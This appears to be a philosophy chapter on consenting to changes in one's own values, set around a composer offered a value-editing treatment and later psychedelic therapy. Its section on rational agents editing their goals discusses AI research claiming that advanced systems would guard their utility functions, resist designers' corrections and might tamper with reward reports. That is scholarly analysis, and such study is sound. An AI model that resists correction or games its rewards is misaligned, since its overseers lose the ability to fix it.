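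Bykvist's rule implies that the composer should take the pill if it would lead her to abandon the opera, stuff envelopes for a living and rate that life 10. Pettigrew's average offers some protection. If her present values rate the envelope life 0, it scores 10(1 − w), which beats 8 only if w is below one fifth. But if a stronger pill would make her rate it 100, she should take the pill unless w is at least 0.92. Pettigrew could reply that the later self should get very little weight because she shares so few of the composer's values. But without a limit on either the weight or the rating, the average will always favor taking a strong enough pill.

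Dale Dorsey tries to avoid this result in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), and later in a book. His character Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one last set of tests to take. She could instead swallow a pill that would make her permanently prefer being a pilot. The pill is easy to take and certain to work, so she can't object that changing one's desires is difficult. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way but thinks that, for her own sake, she should become an astronaut. In his view, a fact can't count in favour of an action if it becomes a reason only because someone performs that action. Faith would value staying a pilot only if she took the pill, so her future satisfaction gives her no reason to take it. By the same argument, the composer should ignore the 9.

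Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires ...*, thinks the pill is just as prudent as the astronaut tests. He suspects that people object to it because they dislike mind-altering pills, because Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for so long, and because being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. He first removes the pill from the example. If Faith would come to prefer being a pilot simply by thinking about it for longer, few people would call it a mistake to keep thinking. He then removes the other two features with a new example, in which Riesen has to paint his house white or grey and has never had a view about the colour. Riesen prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and he will be happy with either, so it doesn't seem to matter what he does.

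Dorsey could reply to the second case with an answer he gave the philosopher David Sobel, who had asked why someone with an unachievable whim shouldn't take a pill to get rid of it. Dorsey said, among other things, that a preference a person would happily swap for another doesn't represent her values in the way that matters. Riesen's preference for white paint may be that kind of preference, unlike Faith's ambition.

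Heathwood's last example is harder to answer. Steven has major depression and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He is too depressed to care about the weather, or about whether he will later like the climate he lives in. He should obviously take the drug that would make him like the cold, and the only reason to choose it is a preference that the drug itself would give him. This counts against Isaacs as well as Dorsey, since Steven's present preferences don't favour either drug.

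Steven's case shows that preferences created by a choice can be reasons for making it. It doesn't show that they can outweigh something a person already cares about, because Steven has no existing preference for the drug to override. A weighted average of the earlier and later selves' preferences can accommodate this difference. Steven's earlier self rates the two outcomes equally, so his later self's preference decides the result however little weight it gets, whereas the composer's earlier self strongly prefers one outcome, and her later self's preference would need enough weight to overcome that.

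Bykvist, Dorsey and Heathwood also ask what would be best for the person choosing, and Dorsey allows that some preferences may not bear on that question, such as wanting something for one's daughter's sake. The composer's wish that people play her music after she dies may not be a wish for her own benefit either. Even if the treatment would be better for her, she could refuse it without being unreasonable, just as parents can give up some of their own happiness for their children.

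## Why being glad afterwards does not justify the change

The clinic could answer most of the composer's doubts by pointing to its former patients, nearly all of whom are glad they had the treatment. People often reason this way about their own choices. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, so she concluded that she should work. This reasoning seems sensible there, but it gives strange results in larger decisions.

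### One argument, four decisions

Stevie is a deaf baby whose parents can choose a cochlear implant, a surgically implanted device that would let him follow speech and learn to talk. If they refuse it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose friendships, interests and character have been shaped by deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad they refused. Harman reasoned that she should stay at her desk because she would later be glad she had, and the same reasoning implies that Stevie's parents should refuse the implant.

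A fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows that a baby would make it much harder to get an education, but she also knows that she would love the child and never wish him away. The fact that she would be glad to have him does not justify conceiving now.

In the last case, a woman might join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being lazy now, and she likes challenging authority. Service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these traits, so she should enlist.

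Harman thinks all three arguments are bad. Few people would defend the girl's argument. The argument about Stevie is more controversial, because Harman believes it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and many deaf people disagree. The Army argument is the hardest to fault. It is also the closest to the composer's case, because the recruit would approve of her new character by that character's own standards.

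Rejecting the arguments by calling the later gladness unreasonable seems unfair to the people who feel it. A woman who had a daughter at fourteen can admit her life would have gone better if she had waited and still not wish for a world without her daughter. Harman makes the bolder claim that once Stevie has grown up, his parents can reasonably prefer him as he is, even if being able to hear would have been better for him in every way they ought to care about.

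### Reflection for Desires

Harman looks for the fault in a principle that seems to support the reasoning, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It applies to a person who reasonably believes two things:

- In the future, she will reasonably prefer that something be true.
- She will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

According to the principle, she should already prefer it now.

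Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. Suppose the composer has good reason to expect that by Friday she will be confident, on sound evidence, that an opera company is solvent. She should be equally confident today, because her Friday self is in effect an expert whose opinion she has learned early. This works because on both days she is trying to believe what is true.

In Harman's view, preferences have no such fixed aim. What a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and who she has become. The mother's love for her daughter gives her a reason for her preference that the fourteen-year-old doesn't have. The girl is a counterexample to the principle because she can predict her later preference perfectly and still be right to prefer waiting.

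Some deaf adults are glad to be deaf and conclude that nobody should cure deafness in babies. They feel that anyone who disagrees must wish these adults had turned out differently. Harman replies that people can value a deaf adult as he is and still choose a cure for a baby, because the baby has not yet lived the life that makes the adult's preference reasonable.

All these cases involve attachment to a particular person, so perhaps the principle still holds in other cases. Harman answers that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a restricted one. That answer is a little hasty, since someone could argue for a restricted version directly. But before the composer could use such a version, she would have to establish that the treatment wouldn't make her worse at judging what is valuable, which is much of what she is trying to find out.

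Harman still thinks she was right to stay in and work. Working was the better choice, which explained both why she should do it and why she would be glad she had. Her expected gladness was evidence that working was better. She treats such gladness as a good reason, but one that further facts can defeat.

### Glad either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy. She will love Tommy and be glad she waited. The reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" therefore leads to the conclusions that she should conceive now and that she should not, and at least one of these is false. The same reasoning may well lead to contradictory conclusions for the composer.

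Harman argues that someone in this position can still choose wrongly. The girl's life would go so much better if she waited that it would be unreasonable not to. Harman also argues that people shouldn't simply choose whatever they would be most glad about. Her example is a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. If the mother had a fifth child, she would be passionately glad of it, and people don't feel that way about having been prudent. But the child would leave the whole family considerably worse off.

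In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) proposes a stricter rule, mainly for parents deciding on behalf of children. Parents should predict the child's attitude to each option and rely on the prediction only if the child would reasonably be glad of one and reasonably regret the other. The rule supports staying in to work over seeing a film, but it does not settle the choice between working and spending the evening with an old friend, because both would be good choices. Stevie would probably be glad either way, so Howard concludes that his mother has to decide on other grounds.

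Even this rule can mislead. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a childless man who rates his present life at 120 and parenthood at 128. If he adopted a child, he would come to rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He would be glad if he adopted and regret it if he didn't, so adopting passes the test of gladness and regret. Yet he seems better off with a slight regret in a life he rates at 120 than with none in a life he rates at 12. His lower ratings may only show that he has become a harsher judge, as in Bykvist's marriage case, but if he is really miserable, his lack of regret does little to make up for it.

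### Three ways approval can mislead

Later endorsement, the later self's approval of the change that produced it, is sometimes unreasonable. Harman imagines a drug that would warp her perceptions so that she made terrible choices, seriously harmed herself and was happy about it throughout. Misleading evidence can have a similar effect, as when an explorer is glad she went on an expensive expedition because she wrongly believes she made an important discovery. Other people can often detect these errors because they can see the harm or the false belief.

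The young mother isn't making an error. Her gladness comes from an attachment that her choice created, and she may know this. Harman, in a 2015 paper on testimony, imagines such a mother saying that she should not have had a child as a teenager, but that she loves her son and is glad she did. She can still criticize the decision, so she can give a fourteen-year-old girl honest advice about having a child.

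Later approval is least informative when the change would have produced it whether or not the change was good. Howard discusses an example from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist could use shock therapy to make a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another. The patient would then sincerely endorse both the new belief and the therapy. The psychiatrist could defend the therapy by saying she will be glad of it, but the only reason he could give for her gladness is that he will have given her the therapy.

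A little arithmetic shows what is wrong with this as evidence. Suppose the composer thinks the clinic's treatment is equally likely to be good or bad for people. If 95 per cent of patients would be glad of a good treatment but only 30 per cent would be glad of a bad one, then meeting one glad patient should raise her confidence considerably:

Probability that the treatment is good = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76

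If 95 per cent would be glad of it even if it were bad, the result is different:

Probability that the treatment is good = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.5

She is back where she started, and a thousand more glad patients would not help.

Value editing tends to make patients more likely to be glad afterwards even when the edit went wrong, because it changes the standard by which they judge the result. A drug for memory doesn't usually do this. If it gave a patient headaches and he still forgot people's names, he would complain. But a value edit that went wrong could leave patients just as satisfied as one that went right.

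Even so, a patient might not approve of the change afterwards. An edit might give him a new desire without touching his higher-order preferences, leaving him with a desire he doesn't want, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The composer would learn a lot from meeting him, but much less from meeting someone whose edit had also changed the values he would need to object.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

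Governments face the same difficulty when they nudge people. The economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew calls this essentially a third-person version of "I'll be glad I did it". The standard works well for someone who wants to take his heart medicine, keeps forgetting and welcomes a text message from his doctor.

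Sunstein's test works less well for people with no settled view. In his example, a woman prefers whichever health insurance plan she gets automatically, whether it is cheap with thin coverage or expensive with better coverage. He admits that it is not entirely comforting when a nudge passes the test by changing what people like, and recalls the end of *1984*, when Winston Smith loves Big Brother. He still thinks the test rules out some nudges, such as a cafeteria rearranged to promote salad that the staff then dislike. To choose among the nudges that pass, he would examine people's welfare directly or see what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice.

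The test treats people's own judgments as authoritative, partly on the ground that they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. This creates the ambiguity that Paul and Sunstein find in transformative decisions, since someone who would be happy either way would give a different verdict in each life. Paul and Sunstein think that direct standards of welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives are comparable. For the composer, the question is again whether her 9 after the treatment is more than her 8 now.

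Pettigrew tries to repair the test. Asking people both before and after a nudge is not enough, because the man whose ratings collapse would approve of adopting both times. Pettigrew instead uses his weighted average of a person's selves. A nudge is legitimate only if the average favours it with the weights the person would use beforehand and also with those he would use afterwards. He tries this on the unhappy parent and on a happier one:

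| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Beforehand, each man gives his present self three quarters of the weight. If either man stays childless, his values don't change, so he will rate that life as he does now.

Happy parent: (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 128) = 38, which is more than 12

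Unhappy parent: (0.75 × 128) + (0.25 × 12) = 99, which is less than 120

So the government may nudge the first man to adopt but not the second. The verdict on the second man seems right. The verdict on the first is awkward, because Pettigrew introduced the happy parent as someone the government should not nudge, since that would change his ends instead of helping him achieve them. With these numbers, the nudge becomes illegitimate only if the man gives his present self more than 29/30 of the weight. The pill that makes a person love anything showed the same weakness in Pettigrew's average.

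Pettigrew does require the government to know how people weight their selves or, if they have never thought about it, to have strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour the nudge. He thinks that without this requirement the government could shape its citizens' ends, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools. The requirement would stop many bad nudges in practice, but it would not protect someone whose weights the government knew and who would be extremely enthusiastic about the change afterwards.

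### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preferences, preferences that have shifted to fit the options available. If all that matters is satisfying preferences, the fox has lost nothing, because he no longer wants the grapes. Elster objected to the way such preferences form. The fox's desire fades because he can't have the grapes, and he doesn't notice this happening. Elster contrasted this process with deliberate character planning, such as a Stoic's efforts to want less.

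If the composer signed the clinic's consent form, she would be planning her character, so Elster's objection doesn't apply to her decision, though it may apply to what she says later. If the treatment took away the concentration that opera requires, she might decide that opera was overrated, for much the same reason as the fox.

Howard applies Elster's idea to a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family. When the clown was a child, his father had broken his legs to make him walk comically, and the old clown blessed him for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude. But he could also have predicted that broken legs would rule out many other careers, so he could not have known whether his son would really love clowning or would only be making the best of things. Howard thinks the father therefore could not rely on the prediction, even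 if he believed that clowning was the best profession in the world.

Howard doesn't think Stevie's mother has to accept the same criticism. She can reasonably believe that a deaf child who learns sign language has as wide a choice of worthwhile lives as one with an implant, and that many of the obstacles he meets will come from other people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes likewise rejects the view that deaf people who prefer their own lives are like the fox.

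Adaptive preferences can also be good for the people who have them. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching is better off than one who spends thirty years wishing she could still play. She may also have discovered something valuable about teaching that she was too busy to notice before, in which case her new preference is sound even though an injury led her to it. Still, her adapting well is no reason to injure another violinist.

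### The earlier self's values have causes too

Howard thinks Rawls dismissed the patient's approval too quickly. Things like upbringing, relationships and physical abilities shape everyone's values, and parents shape their children's values all the time without asking. The patient's approval counts for nothing if the therapy simply implanted it. But if she developed new values over time and can defend them with her own reasons, the therapy's role in starting the process doesn't discredit them. Gerald Dworkin described parental authority as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of what his parents did. A child who hated his piano lessons may come to appreciate them because they taught him to hear more in music.

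This is a serious challenge to the composer. Perhaps she wants her music to last because her father praised her only when she won prizes. If she discounts the patients' approval because the treatment caused it, she should be equally suspicious of her own disapproval. She could reply that her ambition could have faded, as other people's ambitions do, but has survived twenty years of bad reviews and sensible advice from friends, while a value that a clinic has just installed is untested. This is a fair reply, but she has also spent six years on an opera, which gives her a strong motive to believe that an opera is worth that much time. The challenge gives her a reason to trust her present values less, but it doesn't make the patients' approval any more informative.

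Some people whose preferences change have clearly learned something. Sunstein imagines a man who used to enjoy talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't see why anyone would do it. The warnings caused both his new preference and his approval of it, but he also learned about a real danger from them. He could have understood that danger before his preference changed.

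### When approval is evidence

Later approval of a change counts in its favour when the person could have come to regret it instead. The composer can partly check this by asking whether the clinic's patients are less glad of the treatment when their lives have gone badly since. If those who lost their jobs or marriages after the treatment are as pleased with it as everyone else, the patients' approval probably has little to do with how it turned out.

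Later gladness also counts for more when it rests on reasons the earlier self can recognize. Harman recommends asking people why they think their lives are better. If a parent's main reason is that otherwise she would not have had her son, her gladness is weak evidence about whether someone else should have a child. It is better evidence if she has thought about what she gained, what she gave up and how she might have lived instead. One of the clinic's patients might tell the composer that his daughter has started confiding in him. The composer can see the value of that now, while she still has her ambition. If another patient said that he finally understands how silly it is to care about posterity, she would have to take his word for it. He could still be right, since failing to recognize reasons in advance doesn't prove that they are bad. A child who hates the piano, for example, can't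 yet appreciate most of what the lessons will teach him.

Finally, approval is stronger evidence when some of the people who changed regret it. If one in ten patients at a clinic regretted the treatment, its satisfaction rate would be lower than that of the composer's clinic, but its glad patients would be better evidence, because she would know that people could go through the treatment and still object. She would also need to find out whether the treatment had changed the unhappy patients' values. If it hadn't, their regret would show only what she already knows, that people with the old values dislike the treatment.

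## Whether a rational agent would ever edit its own goals

The composer can't learn much from the patients' gladness, and philosophers disagree about how much her own later ratings should count. A simpler argument would avoid both problems. An agent that knows what it wants will judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now, and by that test it should almost always refuse. Most people who developed this argument were thinking about artificial intelligence, because a program might one day rewrite its goals far more precisely than a clinic could rewrite a person's. But the reasoning also applies to people, and its best-known example is about Gandhi.

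### Judging a change by present goals

*Preference stability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone offering Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that taking it would lead him to commit murder, and he thinks the deaths would be bad. Telling him that he'd be delighted with the pill afterwards wouldn't change his mind, because he objects to the killing, not to any regret he might feel.

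The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the same reasoning to machines in a 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He represents an agent's goals by a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible outcome. If an arsonist talked a book-loving agent into wanting to burn books, the agent would set fire to its own library. Omohundro concludes that nearly all sufficiently powerful AI systems would guard their utility functions. In his later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he writes that even a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to make it enjoy checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

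The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), but only about final goals, which correspond to fundamental preferences. He points out that an intelligent agent will change its other goals all the time as it learns more. The composer could therefore switch from opera to string quartets, but she would have a strong reason to keep wanting her music to last, since she is unlikely to bring that about if she stops wanting it.

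### Three agents at a chessboard

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent acts, observes what happens and acts again. The action at step t has two parts:

Action at step t = (what the agent does in the world, the utility function it will have at step t + 1)

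An agent that selects the utility function it already has stays as it is. Any other selection is a self-modification.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, based on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its utility function is this reward. The agent then discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1, by typing a certain command instead of a move.

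A hedonistic agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that a new one would change how it acts.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per move on average while it is trying to win and 0.1 once it has stopped trying, and that each move counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. A steady amount per move is then worth ten times that amount in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. The agents would rate the moves after the decision as follows:

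| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Sets its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other plan could score higher by its own measure. The ignorant agent doesn't care whether it uses the command, so it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goals alone. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already given a proof that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions under some usual assumptions. According to Everitt and colleagues, it showed only that at least one of the best plans involves no modification. They prove that a realistic agent following any of its best plans will keep acting as its original utility function recommends. The agent might still rewrite its code to run faster. The theorem covers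 only changes to the agent itself, so the agent might also tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

The composer could reason like any of the three agents. As a hedonistic agent she would compare 9 with 8 and accept the treatment, as Bykvist's rule recommends. As a realistic agent she would compare 3 with 8 and refuse, as Isaacs would. If she were ignorant in this sense, she would assume that she would work on the opera just as hard after the treatment, so she wouldn't mind whether she had it. People sometimes reason this way. For example, someone may try heroin once, sure that she will decide about the second dose as coolly as the first.

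The theorem does not prove that the composer ought to be realistic. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's success by its original utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want. They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by that measure. Designers have good reason to choose it, but the composer has no designer, and she is still trying to decide whether her original values should be the measure.

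### Dropping a goal without failing at it

One could also doubt that rationality requires anyone to keep a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it has. In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to act on it while she had it.

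*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the desire is a necessary means to getting one.

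The critic seems right about Marian, but Ronya may be right as well. Bykvist's distinction between personal ideals and desires that matter only while a person has them explains why. Most people who like cake don't mind the thought of a future in which they neither want it nor eat it. Marian, by contrast, wants the wall to be blue, and it won't be. Gandhi's wish that nobody be murdered and the composer's wish for her music to last are like Marian's. The argument for keeping one's goals therefore applies to the composer's ambition, though perhaps not to her taste for late dinners. Southan accepts that an agent could have other reasons for keeping a goal, such as its own well-being, and disputes only that instrumental rationality requires keeping it.

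### When changing one's goals pays

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a strange utility function that assigns utility to having a different one, or it might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage space. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more practical. An agent could make itself want revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent, and let its enemies know. If they then left it alone, it would be better off by its old standards.

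Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this third exception. They think that three conditions hold in most cases where a machine would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe what its utility function is.

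In one example, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it has no reason to reward her. Alice expects this, so she is mean. If the machine visibly changed itself so that it would hate to break its word, she could trust it, and both would gain. Similarly, a composer known for spending advances on other projects might win a commission if a clinic could certify that she could no longer break a promise.

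Even this kind of change can backfire. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will avoid a strong castle and destroy a weak one, but if he can't tell which it is, he will only raid the fields. A machine that cannot lie will announce that a strong castle is strong, so if it stays silent, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak. If the machine loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 3 when the fields are raided, it will lose 5 on average if it cannot lie, but only 3 if everyone knows it might.

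The proof about realistic agents doesn't cover cases like these, because it assumes that what an agent observes never depends on whether it has modified itself. That assumption fails when other people react to the change or offer a bribe for it. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor machine might accept payment for adopting the goal of promoting a company's products. Similarly, if the composer's clinic offered to fund performances of her finished works for two hundred years, she might serve her present ambition best by accepting the treatment, even though she would lose that ambition.

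One more exception involves nobody else. Bostrom observes that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone who acts from compassion. An agent with such a higher-order preference could edit its other goals while still judging the change by its present goals.

### A series of small pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi would refuse. But he would accept the same sum for a pill that made him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, because he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, and with 99 per cent of his pacifism he still would not murder anyone. After he takes the pill, he is offered another on the same terms.

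Suppose Gandhi is willing to take five pills but no more, because he can't be sure he would keep to his ideals below 95 per cent. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has already taken five, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. If he is always willing to drop five points below his current level, then after twenty rounds of five pills he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill. He took every pill voluntarily and judged each change by the values he held at the time.

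Gandhi's mistake was to treat the first five pills as a separate decision. A realistic agent would predict what the 95 per cent Gandhi would do next, compare taking the whole series of pills with taking none, and refuse the first one. That seems a waste of a million dollars, so Alexander suggests that Gandhi instead swear to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The arrangement with the friend is probably safer than the oath, since the Gandhi who has taken five pills would rather stop at 90 per cent.

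If the clinic offers the composer the treatment in ten weak doses, she should decide before the first dose when to stop, and give someone else the power to stop her. Ullmann-Margalit recommended small, reversible steps for big decisions, which is good advice for a move abroad but worse advice when each step also weakens the wish to turn back, as each dose would.

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which an agent abandons its original goals more quickly. A machine that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and to build trust, each adopts both goals and weights them equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, peace and a huge supply of thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first machine approved of both changes when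 it made them, but it now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

To prevent this, the machine could have made its first change on the condition that it would never make another that was worse by its original standard. If it repeated the condition each time, every later change would have to be acceptable by the standards of all its past utility functions. Allies might trust such a machine less, however, because its older goals would still constrain it. For a person, the rule would also allow whatever she happened to value first to limit every later change. If the composer had followed it from the age of fifteen, for example, she might never have been able to give up her goal of impressing her piano teacher.

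### Why people are a poor fit

The reasoning behind Gandhi's refusal, which seems obviously right, can also recommend something terrible. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010), a LessWrong post by erratio, compares him with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless and will never improve. Charlie turns down a pill that would cure him permanently and without side effects, because he doesn't want his future self to believe, falsely, that everything is fine. Like Gandhi, he judges the change by his present standards.

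Part of the difference is that Charlie relies on a prediction that his life will never improve, and his depression may have produced that prediction. A commenter on erratio's post points out that he might also care about his family, whom his depression is hurting. But if he cared only about avoiding delusion, and no argument could change his prediction, he would be as consistent as Gandhi, and most people would still want him to take the pill. The argument explains why an agent would protect its goals, but it doesn't show that those goals deserve protection.

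It also assumes that the agent has definite goals to protect. Psychologists have found that people often make up their preferences when asked about them. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, cite an experiment about attending a professor's poetry reading. People first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend saw the reading as a better experience than people first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. McCoy and Ullman suggest that people facing a transformative choice may never have had stable preferences to lose. That is probably too strong a claim about Gandhi's view of murder, or about a wish that has kept someone working on an opera for six years, but it is more plausible for the composer's exact ratings. She might have rated the treated life 5 instead of 3 if the clinic had first asked how much she would pay to sleep well.

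Bostrom offers several reasons why people seem happy to let their values drift. They often don't know precisely what their values are, and they want to be able to find out. Their goals can conflict, so they may want to change some to reduce the conflict. Some people decide to have a child although they don't much like children, expecting to love this one for its own sake. They may want to become someone who loves like that. Philosophers use the term "aspiration" for the effort to acquire a value one does not yet fully have.

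It is difficult to build a realistic agent that is open to correction. Everitt and colleagues note that if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If they designed its utility function to change as it learned more, it would want to turn itself into an agent that had stopped learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is an attempt to construct goals that an agent would allow others to update. Its formal definitions also cover the opposite danger, that an agent might have an incentive to change its own goals. People manage something similar, if imperfectly, when they listen to a friend who says their priorities are wrong but don't go looking for someone to change their priorities.

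The composer can be open to this kind of correction without abandoning her present standards if she also wants to care about what is worth caring about. She could then use Pettigrew's weighted average, include her treated self's rating of the untreated life, and weight each self by the probability that its values are the better ones. If the two selves' scales match, she should accept the treatment when she gives her treated self's values a probability above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. An agent certain of its present values would set that probability at zero and refuse, but few thoughtful people are that certain. Still, her doubts are a better reason to look for evidence than to accept the treatment. A conversation with a retired composer might weaken her ambition if it is foolish and strengthen it if it isn't, whereas the treatment would remove it in either case.

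## Informed consent: the case of psychedelic drugs

Before the clinic could treat the composer, it would need her informed consent, which is the permission a patient gives once she understands what a treatment involves. Doctors and researchers already ask people to consent to a treatment that may change their values. In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, under a therapist's supervision, and talks with the therapist before and afterwards. Researchers have tested it mainly for depression, addiction and the distress of terminal illness. Some patients have recovered, and some have also changed their priorities.

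### What a patient has to understand

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent commits battery. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) lists what ethicists usually require for consent to be informed. The patient must have the capacity to decide, the doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them. The patient must also agree voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation.

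A patient can give informed consent without understanding everything. The size of the needle makes no difference to someone having a blood test, but a woman who wants children needs to know if a drug could make her infertile. Jacobs gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who agrees to a procedure without knowing that it involves a blood transfusion. She accepts the procedure as described to her, but would refuse it if she knew about the transfusion.

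A clinic that offers a value-changing treatment can meet most of these requirements in the usual way. It can test whether the patient can decide, tell her what it knows, and make sure her family isn't pushing her into it. Jacobs thinks the difficult requirement is understanding.

### Jacobs's argument

Jacobs applies Paul's idea of transformative experience to psychedelics. A patient who has never taken one can't know what the session will be like or, more seriously, what she will care about afterwards. His best example is a trial of psilocybin for people who wanted to give up smoking. They smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit about seven times. In later interviews, those who had quit often described quitting, their reason for joining the trial, as one of its least important effects.

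According to Jacobs, informed consent has two main purposes. One is to make sure nobody treats a patient without her permission. People can give permission for things they barely understand. For example, someone who pays $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, for the chance of an unspecified surprise, is making a foolish bet but still choosing it for herself. Consent to medical treatment requires more understanding than consent to a bet, and Jacobs thinks a well-prepared patient can understand enough to authorize psychedelic therapy.

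The other purpose is to help her choose the treatment that best fits her values. Jacobs thinks psychedelic therapy makes this impossible, because she would have to evaluate a life she can't imagine, using values she may not keep. On this view, she can consent to the therapy but can't give informed consent in the sense doctors normally require.

Jacobs argues that doctors can still offer psychedelic therapy. They can't have a duty to obtain informed consent if it is impossible, and they already treat unconscious patients without it. He suggests calling the patient's decision something else, such as a "reflective commitment". Doctors should warn her that the session may be among the most meaningful experiences of her life, that some people dislike its effects, and that her illness may later seem minor to her.

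This argument doesn't clearly distinguish a change in values from ignorance of how they will change. The clinic could tell the composer on its consent form that she will stop caring whether anyone plays her music after she dies. She could judge that change by her present values, as she did when she rated the treated life at 3, and give an informed refusal. Doctors who help a patient choose according to her values normally mean the values she has when she signs, so in practice they follow Isaacs's rule. The rule may be wrong, as the case of Steven and his two antidepressants suggests. But then the disagreement is about which values should count, and a patient could understand the treatment perfectly without settling that question.

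A doctor who offers psilocybin can't tell a patient which of her values will change, if any. The doctor can only describe the changes other people have reported and say how common they are.

### Enhanced consent

In 2021, the bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti proposed an "enhanced" consent in which doctors would tell patients that they may become more outgoing, more open to new ideas, and more spiritual, even if they don't consider themselves spiritual now. Smith and Paul Appelbaum later suggested that patients should also talk to people who have had the treatment. Jacobs supports both proposals but thinks they only narrow the gap in understanding.

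Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, agrees that no description will enable a patient to imagine losing her sense of self. In one of the warnings Smith and Sisti suggest, the doctor admits to being unable to say exactly what some of the experiences are like. But Villiger argues that patients often don't need to imagine them. Someone with depression knows she wants to get out of her present state and can learn that the therapy is an effective way to do so. She can then choose it in line with her own values.

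This argument is convincing for a patient who has been miserable for ten years and has tried everything else, if the treatment works. It is less convincing for a smoker who likes his life apart from the cigarettes, because he has more to lose if his other priorities change. It doesn't apply to the composer, who isn't ill.

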